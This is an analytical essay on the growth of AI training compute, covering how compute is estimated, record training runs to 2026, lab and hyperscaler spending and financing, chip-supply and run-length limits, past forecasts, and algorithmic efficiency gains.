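OpenAI's two methods require either the model's design or details of its hardware, and developers of leading models now often publish neither. Outsiders then have to estimate compute from the little that developers do disclose. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, Epoch AI started from the company's hint that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". For Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection AI, it used the developer's statement that training took 40% of GPT-4's compute, although GPT-4's compute is itself an estimate.

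When Epoch AI has no other evidence of a model's training compute, it estimates the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. The comparison includes only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because less efficient models would need more compute for the same score and so inflate the estimate.

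To test the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which include many of the best recent models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and part of their scores comes from that extra inference compute.

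Estimates of training compute are still very uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, gives a margin of a factor of 10 either way for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones. One Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and another gives 2.1 × 10²⁶. About half of all notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

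Number formats add a smaller distortion. The database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can roughly double a model's FLOP count on the same chips. Spread over six years, that doubling would add about 12% a year to the apparent growth in training compute, but nothing to the bit-adjusted growth in performance per dollar.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

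Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives a simple check on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The table covers later models that had the largest known training run at their release, and compares their training compute with the amount expected if compute had grown fourfold or fivefold a year since GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
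|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |

Until mid-2025, the record-holders lie between the two lines. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest training compute estimate in the database according to Our World in Data, falls below both, at about half the lower prediction and an eighth of the higher one. The record had not quite doubled in fourteen months. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew 3.6-fold a year on average.

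That doesn't refute the fivefold trend, which Epoch AI fitted to the five largest language models at each date, not just the largest. GPT-3 used far more compute than its rivals in 2020, so measuring from it gives a lower growth rate. Measured from Google's Meena, the largest language model in January 2020 at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, growth is 3.9-fold a year. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could also be several times too low, or a larger training run might be missing from the database. Even so, the newest figures suggest growth closer to fourfold than fivefold a year, and perhaps a slowdown since 2025.

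Computing capacity doesn't seem to have slowed in the same way. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that the Abilene site would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

The models trained with the most compute are not always the most capable. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of fivefold a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. An increase of less than threefold works out to under 1.6-fold a year, hardly faster than the growth in how much computing a dollar buys.

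Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a company statement reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is at most about five times the compute used for GPT-4 more than three years earlier. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. Nesov adds that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on 200,000 H100s or their equivalent running 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40% of peak speed.

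So the compute used in the final training runs of the most capable models has mostly not grown fivefold a year. Much of the visible progress since 2023 must therefore have come from other sources.

### What counts as training compute

Until 2024, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, typically took about 100 times as much compute as all later training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make productive use of far more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. If pretraining had taken 100 units and later training 1, the total would fall from 101 to 11.

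OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5, because testing them at full size would have taken too long with competitors close behind. That model, GPT-5, outperformed GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Any further increase would then raise total training compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and by its estimates GPT-6 Astra used 4 to 15 times as much, depending on the figure used for GPT-4.5.

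Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the answers that the model learns from, which raises the question of whether to count it, as with AlphaGo Zero. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. It is harder to decide what to count when a large model writes training data for a smaller one. Counting only the smaller model's run makes it look as if it needed little compute, but adding the larger model's training would count the same compute again for every model that learns from it.

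Scientists at AI companies have begun to publish a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss curve in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) then published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is a closer measure of capability than a FLOP count because it reflects better methods as well as more compute, but Kaplan stresses that it leaves out the whole reinforcement learning stage.

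The usual figures also leave out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's total capacity grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 capacity went to research and training. The total compute behind OpenAI's models was therefore still growing about as fast as the long-run trend in 2025, even though its flagship model that year took less compute to train than the one before.

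## The money that fills the gap, and how long it can grow

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year partly because the company paid for more chips and partly because the chips improved. Growth in training compute divides in the same way:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× a year, and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Their product, 5.2×, is close to the measured 5× annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better hardware for a quarter. Longer training runs count as spending here, because using a chip for twice as long costs twice as much.

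The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers usually estimate the cost of a run from chip time and hardware prices, so the three figures are not independent. They also cover different periods, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. Industry-wide figures provide a better check. Epoch AI uses the published accounts of five large cloud companies to track their capital spending, which grows about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.5, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Some of the capital spending goes on buildings and ordinary servers, so the agreement is partly luck, but the sums are at least of the right size.

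### Three years on a fixed budget

A buyer who spends the same amount every year gets only the improvement in price-performance. Over three years the two cases compare as follows:

- frontier training compute: 5³ = 125-fold;
- compute on a fixed budget: 1.49³ = 3.3-fold.

Extra spending explains the remaining factor of 38. At the slower long-run rate of 32% a year, the fixed budget buys only 2.3 times as much after three years. To get the frontier's 125-fold increase from better hardware alone, the buyer would have to wait 12 years at 49% a year or 17 years at 32%. Raising the budget by a fifth each year would give only a 5.7-fold increase over the three years.

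People who rent chips can do worse than this. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a customer with a fixed budget got about a quarter less time on the same chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the rise and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Heavy spending by frontier labs can make computing more expensive for everyone else, at least for a while.

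### What a training run costs

Few developers publish what a model cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated it for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each in the top ten by training compute when it came out. They charged each run for the value its hardware lost during training. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and the team set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after one year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

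hardware value at the start × training time in years × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors multiply to 0.32. If training one model takes a $100 million cluster three months, the cost is $100 million × 0.25 × 0.32, or about $8 million, plus electricity.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Buying all of GPT-4's hardware would have cost $800 million, 20 times as much. The smaller figure is better for judging whether a model pays for itself, but somebody has to raise the larger one before training can start.

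Costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues also priced the chip time at cloud rental rates, which roughly doubled the costs but gave nearly the same growth, 2.5× a year. Growth rose more, to about 3× a year, when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate from production costs.

For four models, the cost estimates also include experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (including equity), and energy only 2–6%. Higher electricity prices would therefore hardly change the cost of a model, although a power shortage could still delay one.

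The identity fits these older figures less well. Cottier and colleagues used a growth rate of 38% a year for price-performance, and 2.4 × 1.38 is 3.3, well below the 4.2× a year that Epoch AI measured for training compute between 2018 and 2024. The 38% is for 32-bit arithmetic and, as they note, excludes the one-time gains from shorter number formats. Those gains probably explain some of the shortfall.

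An earlier calculation found that if the trend of 2.4× a year continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5× a year, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $3 billion by September 2026.

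The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests a much smaller sum. The model used about 45 times GPT-4's compute, but after three and a half years of growth at 49% a year, each dollar would have bought four times as much compute. That puts the cost of the final run at about 11 times that of GPT-4's, or $440 million. If the compute estimate is too low, the cost estimate is too low by the same factor.

### Who pays

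Growth in developers' total spending has not slowed. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These sums cover research and serving customers as well as final training runs.

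Until recently, investors paid for much of this spending. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection by Anthropic for 2025 of a $5.2 billion loss, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Revenue has since risen very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a yearly rate of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, it exceeds the roughly $90 billion a year that the two companies now spend on compute, so customers could in principle cover that bill, though not necessarily salaries and other costs as well.

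Both companies rent most of their chips, so someone else has to buy them first. The main buyers, often called hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending rose from $95 billion in fiscal 2020 to about $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, according to FactSet (2026), a financial data company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Its projection for the first quarter of 2026 was accurate to within 1%.

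The cash these businesses generate grows 23% a year, while their capital spending grows 70%. Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Based on its trends, Oracle was already spending more than it took in, Amazon was about to, and Microsoft could fund its spending from its own cash until 2028. Once spending exceeds the cash coming in, a company has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep raising its spending. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life.

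### Will lenders keep lending?

Spending on compute can grow faster than the cloud companies' own cash only with outside money, and Anthropic's plans give one indication of how much is available. In November 2025, when its yearly revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind this plan.

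About $34.5 billion of the loans pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the chips in about 16 stages, as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and the chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of any remaining shortfall. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses on these if the tenant fails to pay rent.

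The interest rates indicate roughly how much the guarantees matter. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the $24 billion with Broadcom's protection but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The guarantee is worth at most the 2.75 percentage point difference, because some of that difference may compensate the unprotected lenders for being last in line for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. Most of the deal took shape before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. But only 13% of the money for the chips had no guarantee, so the deal is better evidence of trust in Broadcom and Google than of trust in Anthropic. Guarantors can't take on such risks without limit, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt their own sales just when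 lenders called on them to pay. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* already puts Anthropic's commitments at about eight years of its revenue at the July 2026 rate.

### How long a run can last

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That can't continue much longer, because a developer who starts a very long run is soon using outdated chips and methods.

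Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time for training but allows the use of better hardware and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of length L that finishes on the date achieves useful training in proportion to

L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With uncertainty in the inputs, the range is 6 to 14 months.

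Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, a little less than the rate for the wider group of top-ten models since 2018. At that pace they reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers can make up the difference by using more chips. They can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that a long run must keep the hardware it started with.

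### Building takes longer as projects grow

More chips need more buildings, power and eventually factories. Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait between planning a larger supply of compute and using it:

| What the company has to do | Rough investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
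| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will fund one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next, so a longer wait at each step slows the whole expansion. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

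The estimate rests on little data, and some builders have been much quicker. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A company can also apply for permits before it has the money, and investors may not wait for sales figures if other evidence persuades them. Epoch AI allows that each tenfold step might add four months of waiting instead of eight.

OpenAI's spending has sped up since then, roughly tripling in 2026. But the company and its suppliers planned much of the capacity arriving in 2026 well before, so the largest planned sites may be a better guide to future growth. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has been doubling every seven months and now stands at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028, about 14 months from now. That would be 2.5 times the present record,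 whereas the trend implies a fourfold increase over the same period. The record will fall behind its trend unless someone finishes a larger site first.

### How many chips there are

New chip capacity is growing about 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023, while training compute is growing 5× a year. Capacity growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the change statistically insignificant and suggests that buyers may be between chip generations, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips are only starting to ship. Supply can still jump, as it did when the computing power of Google's TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

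If runs stop getting longer, a run can grow only by using more computing power at once. If training compute then grows 5× a year while new capacity grows 2.5×, its share of new capacity doubles each year (5 ÷ 2.5 = 2). While runs still lengthen by 1.4× a year, the share grows 1.4× a year.

The largest training run's share of the AI chips added each year cannot double forever, but it starts small. If GPT-6 Astra trained for six months at 40% of peak speed, it needed about 150,000 H100s or their equivalent. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year, and the run would have occupied roughly 1% of them. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 64% after six years, so chip supply alone would not stop the largest run from growing before the early 2030s.

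It will constrain the companies sooner, since they also need chips for experiments and for their customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers probably used less than half. Suppose the two companies have 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. When they can no longer raise their share this way, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply unless they take chips from other uses.

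### Two earlier forecasts of the end

People have previously expected spending to run out. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) started from OpenAI's finding that training compute was growing about tenfold a year. Hardware prices were falling far too slowly to compensate, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs.

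The most a private company might spend on one experiment was about $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Spending would take 3.5 to 4.5 years to reach that level from $10 million, a 2,000-fold increase. Carey set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of national output, by comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project and the Apollo programme. Reaching that limit would take five or six years. Brockman had just told Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

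Carey was right that the trend had to break, but it broke well before training costs reached the ceilings he proposed. GPT-4's final run in 2022 cost about a five-hundredth of his $20 billion ceiling for private companies. He had offered the ceilings as upper bounds and said growth might stop sooner. No known training run has come near $20 billion, but the ceilings now look less secure because the five hyperscalers together invest more than twice as much in a year as Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends of early 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain $200 billion of hardware and draw 9 gigawatts.

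*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the same steep trend from later data. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop-day cost about $450. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023, which is as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

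Cheaper hardware made little difference to this calculation. The crossing with US output came five months later if the compute a dollar bought doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two years. The delays were short because compute was growing more than tenfold a year, while doubling every two years is an improvement of only about 40% a year.

Money was one of three limits they identified. They calculated that by the end of 2025, training a model on the trend would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They also expected communication between chips to become a bottleneck. They reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the training of language models over many more processors than the 4,480 GPUs used for one of the largest models of the time.

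Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and might have broken already. It had broken by the time of GPT-3, which used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. Their forecast of what would follow was less accurate. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, but the largest training run has grown about 3,000-fold since GPT-3. By 2024 developers were training models on about 100,000 chips. Lohn and Musser also described a distant milestone, a model with 100 trillion parameters that would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, and judged that a nation state could afford its $2 billion cost. Grok 4, which a private company trained, used about that much compute in July 2025.

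Both forecasts correctly showed that growth of more than tenfold a year could not last, but neither could have predicted the growth of four or five times a year that then continued for years. Today's forecasts call for the same caution, because showing that growth of 5× a year has to end is much easier than predicting what will replace it.

### A slowdown between 2028 and 2030?

Capital spending on AI will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of chips, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. With price-performance growing 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. If it is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, amounts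 that only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

Stock analysts expect spending to fall short of Epoch AI's trend by 2027. Estimates collected by FactSet put the hyperscalers' spending at over $690 billion in fiscal 2026 and over $900 billion in fiscal 2028, or about 14% growth a year. The analysts expect growth to peak in 2026, though their figures for two years ahead deserve some suspicion.

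In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov considers what would happen if companies built training systems worth about $140 billion each by 2028 and then couldn't go higher. Growth in compute would fall from 3.55× a year to 1.4×, the rate he assumes for improvement in price-performance. By his estimate, compute grows about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years.

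One reader objected that this ignores the supply of chips. If factories add 30% to output each year and designs improve by 20%, compute would grow about 1.56× a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate, 1.1× for spending times 1.4× for hardware, and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. Lower profit margins for chip sellers would also help, but only once, and would save less than three years by Nesov's estimate. Nesov pictures a slump with bankruptcies in the early 2030s, then a recovery from a lower base. For this scenario, Nesov assumes that AI produces no transformative advance in the meantime, but does not particularly expect that to be true.

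The strongest evidence that spending can keep growing is revenue. Combined sales at OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, or that each advance in ability may open a new market. There are faint signs of slowing within 2026, since sales nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. If sales kept tripling every year, they would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call that calculation very naive, but it gives a rough date by which either growth will have slowed or the economy will have changed radically.

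Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. Suppose new capacity has been growing 2.5× a year and annual spending then stays flat. Each year's spending buys 49% more compute than the year before, and old chips keep working. The total stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, about fivefold altogether if no chips wear out. Epoch AI therefore expects no "wall" in 2029. Companies could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI does expect progress to slow, because more compute has been associated with more capable models and because researchers with less compute run fewer or smaller experiments, which makes better algorithms harder to find.

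The table shows the effect on products with fixed budgets, calculated from the spending identity. Each row applies if price-performance keeps growing 1.49× a year and spending on the largest training runs grows at the rate in the left-hand column.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in training compute per year | Training compute after 3 years | Multiple of a fixed budget's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
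| 3.5× (recent training costs) | 5.2× | 142× | 43 |
| 1.7× (hyperscalers' recent trend) | 2.5× | 16× | 4.9 |
| 1.14× (analysts' estimates to 2028) | 1.7× | 4.9× | 1.5 |
| 1× (flat) | 1.49× | 3.3× | 1 |

If spending stops growing, frontier compute grows only as fast as the compute a fixed budget can buy. The frontier keeps its existing lead, but the lead stops widening. Anyone who extrapolated from the frontier's recent growth would then overestimate the frontier's future compute too.

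## Better algorithms: the same result from less computing

Research also improves training methods, model designs and data each year, which lets developers reach the same performance with less computing. Algorithmic efficiency measures this gain. It triples if a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result. Researchers multiply a model's actual training compute by the gain to get its effective compute, so 10²⁴ FLOP used with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

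*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early study of algorithmic progress, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 image-recognition performance fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. This method works only for tasks that the older network could already do. For a task far beyond AlexNet, the saving would be too large to mean much, so the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in the field.

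### Fitting a scaling law that shifts with time

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its error at predicting text) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with time, even when the real ones stay the same. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

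They fitted the formula to about 180 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. With updated data, the interval is much wider, from 1.5× to 64× a year, according to a February 2026 review for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors.

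Ho's review criticizes his own paper's formula for assuming that every developer has equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median gain across levels is 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×. These trends are often fitted to only a few models. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million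 times.

A single comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. Ho now guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but he includes training after pretraining, which his 2024 paper left out. This evidence supports an estimate of several times a year, but not one much more precise.

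### Gains that grow with scale

The fraction of compute that a better method saves can depend on the size of the training run, but most of these estimates assume it is constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including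 published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which they did not test, raises the total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

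- replacing LSTMs with early transformers: 352×;
- dividing compute better between parameters and data, as the Chinchilla paper recommended: 3.7×;
- improvements that help equally at every scale: 2.6×.

Before rounding, these gains multiply to 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. On this account, much of the progress came from a couple of inventions becoming more useful as developers spent more on compute, rather than from a stream of new inventions.

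The measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year, efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers, which measures as no progress.

The weak point in the conclusion about 2023 models is that it extrapolates the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. Ho thinks data may account for most of the progress, since developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Data would also better explain why models improved in the year before his review, when training compute grew little.

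*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the result. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were paying for large scale. If so, researchers who wanted efficient small training runs might find more ways to achieve them than the past record suggests.

### What a small model gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. They conclude that developers with small budgets have gained little more from algorithms than from hardware.

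This does not apply directly to the small model in a phone, because the scale that matters here is training compute, and a small model can be trained with a lot of it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model can take as much compute as training Chinchilla did, which is about 45 times the level to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. A large company's phone model can therefore benefit fully from the transformer, but a model that a start-up or university trains on a few chips may not.

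Small models could still gain less than the headline rate from now on. If a product's training budget stays the same, its developer benefits from new inventions but not from the extra savings that older inventions bring at larger scale.

A saving in training compute doesn't bring an equal saving in running the model. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N², so it grows with the square of the model's size. A method that cuts training compute to a third therefore shrinks the model, and the compute for each token, by a factor of only √3, or 1.7. Developers can reduce the compute for each answer further by training a smaller model on more data, using fewer active parameters or shortening the answers. For a product, it is therefore better to measure the cost of running models directly.

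### The price of a benchmark score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run each model on three benchmarks. They collected per-token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from old web pages of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and used the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used, which came from Epoch AI's records. A model with cheap tokens can therefore still be expensive to run if it uses many of them.

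The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). For each, the team fitted

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main analysis dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a careful buyer would not choose it.

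| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | too few models |

The paper summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

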